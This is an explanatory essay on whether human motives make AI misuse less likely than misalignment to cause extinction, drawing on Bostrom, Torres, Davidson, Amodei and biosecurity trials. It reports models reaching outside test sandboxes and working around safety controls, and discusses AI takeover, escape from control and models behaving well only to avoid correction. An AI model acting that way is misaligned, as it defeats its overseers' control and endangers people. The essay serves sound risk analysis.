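# Whether human motives limit the damage done by AI misuse

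## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Powerful AI systems could do great harm in two broad ways. A person could use one to hurt other people, which writers on AI risk call misuse, or the system could itself pursue something that nobody wanted it to pursue, which they call misalignment. Some of these writers hold that misuse is much less likely to end in human extinction, because people who misuse AI nearly always want things that only living people can provide.

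In the first case, the president of a mid-sized country gets hold of an AI that carries out every order. It reads the country's messages, picks out anyone who might organise a strike and flies the drones that police the streets. A few thousand opponents die in prison. Resistance then stops because the president no longer depends on officers who might refuse to shoot. He rules for decades. He never considers killing the population, because he wants people to tax and crowds to cheer him.

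In the second, a company trains an AI to design and run chip factories. An undetected fault in training leaves the system with the goal of building as much computing hardware as it can. It does not hate people, but they use land and electricity, and some of them could switch it off. Once it can run mines and factories without human labour, its goal gives it no reason to keep anyone alive.

The self-interest argument generalises from cases like these to the claim that AI misuse rarely threatens extinction, because misusers want to survive and to rule or profit from other people. This claim is about how bad misuse gets, not how often it happens. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that misuse catastrophes are twenty times as common as misalignment catastrophes, and that each misuse catastrophe is a tenth as likely to kill everyone as each misalignment catastrophe. Misuse would then account for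 twice as much extinction risk as misalignment, even though the argument would be right that a single misuse catastrophe is less likely to cause extinction.

### Misuse, misalignment and the border between them

Misuse is harm that results when an AI system does what a person asks and the person's aim or recklessness is the source of the harm. The definition includes recklessness because someone who has an AI write a self-spreading program just to see how far it gets may not intend any harm. Misalignment is harm that results when an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not want it to have.

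Some cases fall near the border between misuse and misalignment. In *Agential Risks*, a survey of the kinds of agent that might destroy humanity, Torres (2016) points out that programmers could deliberately build a hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. On the definitions above, that is misuse, because the machine has the goal its makers wanted. The case of a reckless developer who ends up with an AI nobody can control is harder to classify. The recklessness is human, but the developer did not choose the AI's goal, so misalignment seems the better label.

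Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Torres calls the second kind "stagnation" and compares it to living permanently with the life chances of present-day North Koreans or Paleolithic people. The president in the first case does not cause an existential catastrophe as long as the rest of the world goes on without him, but he would if his rule became global and permanent.

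In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom words the idea slightly differently, as the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent blighting of its potential. If the chip-making AI killed everyone and carried on building, intelligent life from Earth would arguably still exist, so only the second half of his wording could apply. Whether any people are left is a plainer test when asking if human motives limit the damage.

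### Why an AI with almost any goal might be dangerous

The second case works only if a goal with nothing hostile in it can lead to everyone's death. The usual reason for thinking it can is called instrumental convergence. More electricity, money and computing power would help an agent with almost any goal, such as proving theorems or stacking boxes. Being switched off would end its progress, and having its goal rewritten would be nearly as bad, because it would then pursue something else. So an agent that plans ahead has a reason to gather resources and to resist anyone who might stop it, even if nobody gave it those aims on purpose. Nearly any starting goal leads to these same aims, which is why people speak of convergence.

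Torres pairs this with the "orthogonality thesis". If intelligence is the ability to find means to one's ends, it does not restrict those ends, so a very capable system could have a goal that people find pointless. The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, which could use the atoms in human bodies as material. A goal that concerns people can also be dangerous, since a system whose goal was to end human sadness might do so by killing everyone.

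"Nearly any" needs qualifying, though. An agent with a small goal that it can finish quickly gains little from seizing a power station, and one that does not plan ahead has no reason to avoid being shut down tomorrow. An agent can also want more resources without wanting all of them, particularly if taking them means starting a fight it might lose. Instrumental convergence supports the narrower claim that if a misaligned AI plans over long periods, has an open-ended goal and can beat human opposition, its goals do not protect human survival.

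The same logic applies to people. The president in the first case also gathers resources and resists removal, and he would do both whatever his final goals were. He differs from the chip-maker in that he has to breathe the same air as everyone else, and most of what he wants depends on other people's labour, obedience and admiration. An AI that could do the work of his farmers and soldiers would remove part of that dependence, but not all of it.

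Current systems show a weak form of resource-seeking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), most of which a model could solve only by getting out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. The models sought access because the task required it, so they were still pursuing the goal they had been given. In real use, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 records rare cases of the model working around safety controls, again to finish the user's task and with no sign of an independent goal. The fall to 3.1% is only partly reassuring, because Mythos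 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than earlier models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### A scale of damage

"Human motives limit the damage" could refer to very different levels of damage, so it helps to define some thresholds. The middle one is Bostrom's "civilizational devastation", which he defines as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. He set the threshold below extinction because he was asking when the danger would justify drastic remedies such as mass surveillance or much stronger global governance, and he thought something well short of extinction would be enough.

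| Level | What it means | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands dead | An attack or accident on the scale of a city | No |
| Millions dead | A war, genocide or epidemic that most of the world survives | No |
| Civilizational devastation | Bostrom's threshold: 15% of people dead, or world output more than halved for over a decade | Only if humanity never recovers |
| Lasting tyranny | Rule over humanity that nobody can overthrow, whatever the death toll | Yes |
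| Extinction | Every human being dead | Yes |

The number of deaths does not rise steadily down the table. A lasting tyranny might kill fewer people than a large war, but it sits near the bottom because of the future possibilities it would rule out.

Different motives limit harm at different points on the scale. A ransomware gang wants victims who can pay and would mostly prefer that nobody died. A government that wants to wipe out one ethnic group may be willing to kill millions but want its own people to flourish afterwards. Someone who wants to rule the world has no reason to stop short of lasting tyranny, because that is the aim. Only an omnicidal person, someone who wants every human dead, has a motive that sets no limit anywhere on the scale.

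So the self-interest argument could be entirely right about the last row without giving any reason to worry less about the one above it. This matters to anyone concerned with existential catastrophe in general, since both rows count as existential catastrophes. It also affects what the evidence can show. A finding that few attackers want millions of deaths would support a limit at the second row, but not a limit on someone who wants to rule the world.

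### What a catastrophe by misuse needs

Misuse ends in catastrophe only if someone has a motive, has the means to act on it, succeeds in the attempt, and causes effects at least as far-reaching as they intended. The self-interest argument is mainly about motive, and the other three conditions determine how much motive matters.

Torres imagines a world in which every citizen has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. To cause extinction on purpose, a person would have to be suicidal as well as omnicidal, which rules out most of the actors people usually worry about. States and most terrorist organisations want to survive, and even suicide bombers usually die to help their group survive. Bostrom calls the few who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Causing a permanent collapse or stagnation requires less extreme motives. Torres notes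 that somebody could try to cripple civilization permanently without meaning to injure anyone.

Motives are distinct from means, but the two are often hard to tell apart in the historical record. Experts do not believe that any group other than a state has ever had a nuclear weapon. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and partly to the difficulty of making the several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. The absence of nuclear terrorism is therefore weak evidence about how many people would have liked to commit it.

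AI bears most directly on means, and by November 2026 the developers' own assessments put it further along in hacking than in biology. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 5 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model for vetted customers. OpenAI says this model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Anthropic places its own newest model, Mythos 5.2, below the tier for fully autonomous cyber operations with novel offensive tools. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic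 judged in September that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It also placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold for replacing those experts. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated that model High for biological and chemical risk, one step under Critical. The public gets these models with safeguards that block much of this help. The companies write the thresholds and assess their own models against them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's biology verdict but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed it.

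People who have the means to carry out an attack can still fail. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people, but their propane bombs failed. Torres notes that all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died if the bombs had gone off. Besides giving instructions, an AI that can troubleshoot might help attackers succeed when they would otherwise have failed.

The self-interest argument is weakest on the last requirement, that the damage stops roughly where the person wanted it to. Torres distinguishes "terror", where an agent means to cause the catastrophe, from "error", where it happens by accident, and thinks far more people could cause one by error. The same distinction applies within misuse, because an attacker who intends great harm may still cause more than they intended.

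Whether most of the extinction risk comes from people who want extinction can depend on how often lesser attacks run out of control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people have the means to carry out an attack and try to. One wants to kill everyone and has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, which contributes 0.01 expected extinctions. The other 999 want to do less harm and succeed half the time, but 1 in 10,000 of their successes runs out of control and kills everyone. Together they contribute about 0.05 expected extinctions, five times as much as the one who wants extinction. If the chance of losing control is 1 in a million instead, their contribution drops to about 0.0005, and the one who wants extinction accounts for nearly all the risk.

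## The self-interest argument and the main objections to its logic

As a numbered list, the self-interest argument runs:

1. A person who misuses an AI system directs it towards that person's own ends.
2. Nearly all human ends require the person who has them, and at least some other people, to be alive.
3. So misuse that goes to plan nearly always leaves survivors.
4. A misaligned AI's ends need not require anyone to be alive.
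5. So a misuse catastrophe is less likely to end in extinction than a misalignment catastrophe.

Step 1 is close to a definition, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 5 needs two premises that the list does not include. The first is that misuse would go to plan most of the time, or else go wrong in ways that usually leave survivors. The second is that misaligned AIs would often have goals incompatible with human survival. This is needed because "need not" expresses only a possibility, while the conclusion compares probabilities.

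### Why most human ends need other people

Torres gives the fullest defence of step 2, using a doomsday-button test that rules out everyone except people who are both suicidal and omnicidal. Torres calls this combination "true omnicide" and says North Korea and al-Qaeda fall short of it because each wants to change humanity rather than destroy it.

In a shorter article the same year, *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) looked at what particular groups would lose. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and the Islamic State could not control the Middle East if it were destroyed. A rational North Korean leadership would avoid an all-out nuclear exchange because the resulting nuclear winter could ruin harvests and weaken its control over any territory it held. Torres allows for exceptions, including apocalyptic terrorists, some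 future ecoterrorists and people like school shooters, who want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

These examples support step 2 better for organisations than for individuals. A political movement needs a population to govern or convert, but one angry person may have no programme. Torres's test also requires less than the word "suicidal" suggests. The agent need only "devalue its own post-catastrophe survival". Someone can do that without wishing to die, by caring more about something else, and a person who expects to die soon anyway gives up little.

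### Why a misaligned AI's ends might not

The chip-making AI shows how step 4 could come true. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give a reason to think that goals as dangerous as that AI's would be common. People need very specific conditions to flourish, and only a narrow range of changes to those conditions would be good for them, so most possible goals of a very powerful AI would be bad for them. They compare the situation to learning that superintelligent aliens with unknown intentions are on their way, with the power to enslave or annihilate humanity. Nobody would feel safe, even if every theory about the aliens' behaviour were worthless.

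The premise that most possible goal structures have no place for humans is common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, attributes 14 chains containing this premise to 12 speakers. That is evidence of how often people make the argument, not of whether it is right. The premise is weak because training does not pick a goal at random from all possible ones. Developers train AI systems largely on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people like, so the resulting goals might be much closer to human ones than a random draw would be. On the other hand, trained systems have often learned a goal that matched the intended one only in the situations they met during training. How often misalignment would be lethal therefore depends on how close the learned goals come to the intended ones, which nobody knows.

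Some writers on international politics make a similar comparison. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn the United States against racing China to build superintelligence because a rival might get there first, the race might start a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. Of these risks, they describe loss of control as a possible threat to "our very survival". A state with a decisive lead could replace today's system of independent countries with a hierarchy that it heads. An AI that escaped control might head that hierarchy itself and, unlike a conquering state, might not need human subjects.

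### Aims, results and the people outside the plan

Steps 1 to 3 cover only what people aim at, so they leave out plans that go wrong and risks that people knowingly accept for some gain. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) writes in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that virtually nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. The self-interest argument rules out a motive for causing extinction, but people could still be indifferent to a 1 per cent chance of it.

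It also permits nearly anything short of extinction, because "at least some other people" could mean a very small number. Suppose a ruler has machines to grow food, make goods and fight, and wants nothing from humanity except an admiring court of 10,000. Step 2 would still be true of him if he let the other 8 billion or so people die, and the 10,000 might not survive long afterwards either.

There is a reasonable case that such a ruler would still want a human court. Beyond food and safety, most of what people want concerns other people. They want to be loved, obeyed, envied or feared, and an imitation might not satisfy that. Others could argue that an AI companion could be funnier, more loyal and better company than any courtier, and that a dictator who cared about nobody would have no reason to prefer the human. History can't settle this, because no ruler has ever been able to choose between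 the two. Past conquerors spared people partly because they needed soldiers and farmers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the general problem in terms of an "alignment target", the group whose goals an AI pursues. They are concerned with AGI, meaning AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people do. If the target is a small group, the AI gives no weight to the aims of anyone outside it, so there is no limit to how badly those people could fare. The group could take power covertly, or manipulate whole populations into accepting this willingly. If the target included every being whose interests matter morally, the problem would disappear, at least in theory, because nobody would be excluded. But a company or government that controls the AI has strong incentives to choose a narrower target.

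The self-interest argument is even less reassuring when people are cruel. A sadist needs living victims, and so does anyone who wants revenge through an enemy's prolonged suffering. The dependence on other people that makes extinction unlikely also makes these outcomes possible. An AI that wanted only chip factories would have no reason to keep anyone in pain.

### Human takeover against AI takeover

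Tom Davidson makes this last point as part of his case in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asks whether it would be worse for a person to take over the world using AI than for an AI to do it. He compares how good or bad the whole future would be, so extinction is only one consideration.

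He begins by arguing that today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still does, whereas developers can choose what to reward and can watch a model's behaviour much more closely than a society can watch its members. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human.

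But an average AI or human would not seize power, and Davidson's key step is to compare only those that would. This matters because the values of future AIs are much more uncertain than those of people. In an example with invented numbers, the values of AIs and people are scored out of 100, the scores follow a bell curve, and only those scoring below 30 would seize power.

| Group | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) | Average score of those who would seize power |
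|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 10 | 26 |
| AIs | 60 | 30 | 14 |
| Humans, if they vary more | 50 | 20 | 19 |

AIs start out better than humans on average, but they also vary more, so more of them fall far below the line. As a result, the AIs that would seize power are worse than the humans who would. This is not decisive, because if people vary more than one might think, the humans who would seize power are also worse and most of the gap closes, as the bottom row shows.

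Davidson then adjusts both figures. He thinks whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their respect for law, property and cooperation, and only partly on what they want in the long run, so a cut-off on values is not quite the right picture. An AI takeover would show that attempts to make AIs accept human control had failed, but it would be weaker evidence that attempts to give them decent goals had failed. For humans, he expects strong selection for "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). He also thinks people are more likely than AIs to do evil things out of sadism or revenge, although a dictator who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people. He worries that future AIs will spend most of their training on automated tasks, which reward productivity and not kindness, so they might use the future for something with almost no value to people.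 Overall, he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

The most direct reply is that very few competent people want human extinction, while the goals of an AI that has seized power are unpredictable and many of them would leave no one alive. Survivors of even a dreadful tyranny keep some chance that things will improve. Davidson mentions that some humans may not care about extinction as such, but he does not say how many. The forum post *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* goes further and suggests that a single powerful human with no concern at all for others might plausibly take control in a way that ended in extinction. On that view, the risk depends on how much the agent cares about people, whether or not the agent is human. Nearly everyone cares a little, though, and a person with no concern at all is much rarer than the average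 dictator.

A second reply is that good behaviour in training would reveal little about what an AI capable of planning a takeover would do with power. Whatever its real goal, such an AI would have a reason to behave well, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it. Davidson thinks developers could keep up by monitoring what AIs do and even what they think, perhaps using trusted systems to check slightly more capable ones. The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard alignment is. An AI that slips out of control may still have mostly decent values if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, the selfless models of 2025 are a poor guide to later ones.

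None of this refutes the claim that misuse is less likely to kill everyone. Even if Davidson is right about which takeover is worse, a human takeover could still be more likely to leave survivors. To conclude from this that misuse is less bad, one also needs to argue that extinction is worse than whatever the survivors would live through.

### More cases at lower risk

Frequency can outweigh a lower risk per case, and Torres shows how quickly small risks add up with an example about accidents. Suppose 500 people in a world of 10 billion each have a button that would destroy civilization, and each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that nobody presses it is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1 per cent. Disaster within a decade is therefore about 99 per cent likely, even though each button-holder is very careful. The calculation relies on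 two assumptions, that the mistakes are independent and that anyone with the means could destroy civilization in a single act.

The number of misuse cases also depends on how well alignment goes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a dictator needs an AI that follows orders, and that nobody can carry out a long plan with an AI that nobody can control. Progress on alignment should therefore reduce the number of AI takeovers and increase the number of human ones. They think some current techniques already have this effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, which makes it better at doing what users ask, even when their aims are bad. Training the model to refuse harmful requests counteracts this, but they regard that protection as shallow because a little further training can undo it. They argue that the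 trade-off is not inevitable, since some approaches, such as giving AIs only limited goals, might reduce one danger without increasing the other.

Alignment also comes in degrees, which creates a problem for the self-interest argument. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a partly aligned AI might be reliable enough for a single catastrophic act. Ruling the world for decades requires much more reliability, because the AI has to keep following its owner's wishes as they change. So people who want to destroy, whose motives do least to limit the damage, may get an AI good enough for their purpose before people who want to rule do. A single act might still not kill everyone, which is much harder than killing many people.

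The philosopher Michael Huemer ranks misuse as the greater danger in a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*. This ranking need not conflict with the self-interest argument. Misuse can be the greater danger overall because it happens more often or because it makes tyrannies possible, even if a typical case is less likely to end in extinction. A higher ranking for extinction risk alone would also be compatible with the argument if misuse catastrophes were common enough.

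### Outcomes that are both misuse and misalignment

Some critics think the comparison itself is flawed, because many bad outcomes don't fall neatly under either misuse or misalignment. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, whose business is struggling. He can buy a strategy-planning AI that will make his company thrive. Bob suspects that if everyone does this, the AIs will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as business owners keep using petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a disaster. Eventually the AIs, whose goal is for certain businesses to succeed on paper, use all the resources in the universe to support thriving twenty-first-century companies.

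Grace asks whether this outcome is misuse, misalignment or an accident. The strange values that win are the AIs', which suggests misalignment. Bob knowingly chose the outcome because he preferred it to a long human future with a worse business, which suggests misuse. Lawmakers and the AI's makers never meant to leave the decision to Bob, so from their side it looks like an accident. Grace concludes that the outcome required both a selfish Bob and a misaligned AI, and she regards this as a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

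On the definitions given earlier, Bob's case counts as misalignment, because the AIs pursue something that their makers and users did not want, even though Bob foresaw it. The case still raises a difficulty for step 2. Bob's self-interest is ordinary. He wants to live well among other people, and he does. But his wants mostly concern his own lifetime, so they do nothing to prevent a catastrophe that arrives centuries after his death.

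Krueger objects to the division between accident and misuse for a related reason. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, which in his view excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the outcome. He thinks most of the risk is "structural", as with climate change, because it comes from incentives that lead many people to cut corners. Several people who replied to him defended the distinction. One argued that it is useful to separate an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from an AI that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Newcomers tend to assume the second and have trouble taking the first seriously.

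Another reply to Krueger greatly affects the self-interest argument by proposing that if someone tries to become dictator and fails to align the AI, the result should count as an accident, because the person's wishes no longer make any difference. Suppose (with invented numbers) that ten people try to take over the world with AI. Seven succeed and rule over survivors, and three lose control of their AIs, one of which kills everyone. If the failures count as misalignment, misuse has caused no extinctions in seven cases and misalignment has caused one in three. If all ten cases count as misuse, it has caused one extinction in ten. The first way of counting makes human motives look like a perfect safeguard, even though the events are the same.

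The first way of counting matches the label given earlier to the reckless developer whose AI nobody can control. But it means that step 5 gives no reason to dismiss would-be dictators as a threat to human survival, because their attempts would be one way that misaligned AI comes about.

### Whether a misaligned AI would also spare people

The objections so far have been that misuse is more dangerous than it looks, but step 4 is also open to the objection that misaligned AI is less likely to kill everyone than it looks. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues apply the self-interest argument to machines in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that a superintelligence would have its own reason to preserve humanity, because AI depends on people to mine metals, ship parts, run power plants and build chip factories, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. They expect cooperation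 to be far more likely than competition.

The authors accept that the dependence could end. If all of that production were automated, a superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous or a drain on resources. They consider this unlikely for the foreseeable future because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and because each step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene. Their argument therefore mainly covers the period before full automation, and an AI that planned ahead could cooperate until it no longer needed people. Full automation would also remove part of people's reason to spare each other, but they would keep whatever part comes from wanting company, love or an audience.

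Another reason to expect survivors does not rely on dependence. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research expects that unlimited industrial expansion by AIs in charge would cause extinction if they had no motive to keep humans alive. But a very small motive might be enough, because keeping people alive would take a tiny fraction of the resources such an AI could command. People already devote more than a billionth of the world's resources to the welfare of monkeys (a billionth is only a little over $100,000 a year), and an AI that cared that much about humans might spare them. For this reason, some researchers who expect AI takeover to be a disaster still think literal extinction is less likely than not.

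The monkeys are an imperfect example, because people have destroyed much of their habitat without wishing them any harm, and their numbers have fallen steeply. An AI might also care less about humans than humans care about monkeys, or not at all. Even an AI that cared slightly about people might not leave them as they are. Redwood Research considers the possibility that training would leave an AI with specific preferences about humans, and that the AI would alter people so drastically without their consent that it had in effect killed them. It considers this unlikely to be a large factor, but not negligible.

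If these arguments for survival are right, the gap between misuse and misalignment narrows but does not necessarily close. Suppose an AI takeover killed everyone half the time instead of always, and a human takeover did so one time in twenty. The human takeover would still be only a tenth as likely to cause extinction. These figures are made up, and nobody has good estimates, but they show that step 5 can hold even if an AI takeover is far from certain to kill everyone.

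The concession gives little reassurance about existential catastrophe more broadly. Asked about humanity's future relationship with computers, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly said that, with luck, they might keep us as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that people should not want to be kept as pets even by a friendly superintelligence, because it would still be in charge. Humans who survive only at the discretion of a ruler they can never remove are in the same row of the damage scale whether the ruler is a person or a machine.

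## How a rare destructive motive adds up when many people have the means

Step 2 of the self-interest argument is that nearly all human ends need other people to be alive. The exceptions are the ends of people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and how much these people matter depends on how many of them can get a weapon destructive enough for their aims. Bostrom explores this with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes".

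### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had also found that anyone could set one off with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could only persuade other physicists not to publish by telling them why, and anyone he told could pass it on. If he got the American government to ban nuclear physics, the dismissed students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Confiscation would fail too, because glass and metal are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people flee the cities and governments execute anyone they catch with banned materials. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody has the parts or the skill to make another bomb.

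If many people had the means to cause mass destruction, very few would have to want it for it to happen. Bostrom's potential bombers include nihilists, extortionists, people avenging a real or imagined wrong, and people who just want to see what happens. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out a bombing whatever the punishment. In a world of over 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000 bombers. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and surveys can check it only indirectly.

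Most of these bombers would not want everyone dead. The extortionist wants money, and the avenger wants one city to suffer. So the self-interest argument could be right about nearly all of them, and their separate attacks could still add up to civilizational devastation. Extinction is harder to cause this way, since even destroying every large city would leave billions of people alive at first.

Bostrom argues that the more damage a weapon does in a single use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities might escape destruction. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

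### The arithmetic

Suppose N people have the means to carry out a catastrophic attack. Each of them tries in any given year with probability p, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. A particular person then succeeds in a particular year with probability ps. The chance that nobody succeeds in T years is (1 − ps) multiplied by itself NT times, which for small ps is very close to exp(−NpsT). So the chance of at least one success is

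1 − exp(−NpsT)

and NpsT is the expected number of successes. In the table below, s is 1 per cent and T is 50 years. All the numbers are illustrations and not estimates.

| People with the means (N) | Yearly chance that each tries (p) | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

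People in the first two rows are equally peaceful and equally incompetent, and the rows differ only in how many people have the means. For a weapon like the pathogen, the last column is the one that matters, because one success is enough. For easy nukes, the expected number of successes would have to reach the hundreds.

Reducing the number of willing people helps much less when many people are able. Halving p halves the risk in the first row, with 1,000 able people, but lowers it only from 99 to 92 per cent in the third. Bostrom likewise thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive a new one would be. If it lets an ordinary person kill a million people, it might about as easily let them kill a hundred million, or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate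 civilization could therefore range from one to many thousands, and halving the residual helps only if that number lies between the residual's new size and its old one.

### Skill and malice

The formula assumes that everyone with the means is equally likely to use them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests instead that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, and that this has so far kept people safe. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a disciplined person with a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

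Amodei worries that a capable AI would break this motive-ability correlation. It could give a violent loner, who lacks the skill and patience to do much damage, the abilities of a trained virologist. N would then grow, and the people joining the group would be more dangerous on average than those already in it. Suppose N rises from 1,000 to a million and the newcomers are ten times likelier to try. The expected number of successes then rises about 10,000-fold, the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table. If the newcomers' attempts were only a tenth as likely to succeed, the rise would be about a thousandfold.

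Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that bad actors may not use what AI offers. Biological attacks might infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people and don't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent individuals. They could also take months, and most disturbed people lack that patience. He considers this flimsy protection. Some ideological terrorists are patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were, and future weapons that target people of a particular ancestry could attract attackers with other motives. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible, but thinks there is a serious risk of a major one over a few years and millions of people.

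His reply that a rare motive "only has to materialize once" holds only if s is high enough for one attempt to matter. He also describes deaths "potentially in the millions or more", which supports worrying about the second row of the damage scale, and perhaps the third, much more directly than worrying about extinction.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković complains that the question of who belongs to the residual has received little attention. He compares the residual to the richest 1 per cent, whose membership changes every year, and concludes that investigators should ask what experiences put someone in it. He argues that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of its members. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and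 later invites aliens to invade Earth.

The suggestion affects the choice of remedies, though a character in a novel is not evidence of how often this happens. Bostrom thinks that stopping the residual might require surveillance of everyone. Ćirković warns that wider surveillance and policing could radicalise more people, even if governments meant well. In the formula, such a policy would lower s and raise p.

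### Whether AI has enlarged the group so far

The largest public experiment on this question suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 had not increased N by much. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

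Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. That difference is well within what chance would produce. The AI group did get further, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

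So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one process. Even the 6.6 per cent is therefore higher than the share of novices who could do the whole thing unaided.

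A 1.4-fold gain is far smaller than the thousandfold rise in N in the illustration. But the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues themselves advise against using it to estimate the worst case for frontier models, and Anthropic's later assessment of Mythos 5.1 was less reassuring.

AI seems to help novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, which included written questions and coding tasks. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.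 The difference between these results and those of the laboratory trial suggests that hands-on skill is still a barrier, and that an AI can contain far more knowledge about an experiment than a beginner can get from the AI.

Developers have run smaller trials, with mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a 2024 Anthropic trial that found no significant benefit from Claude 3 and a later one that found a 2.53-fold benefit from Claude Opus 4. The later result fits Amodei's statement that by mid-2025 Anthropic's models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

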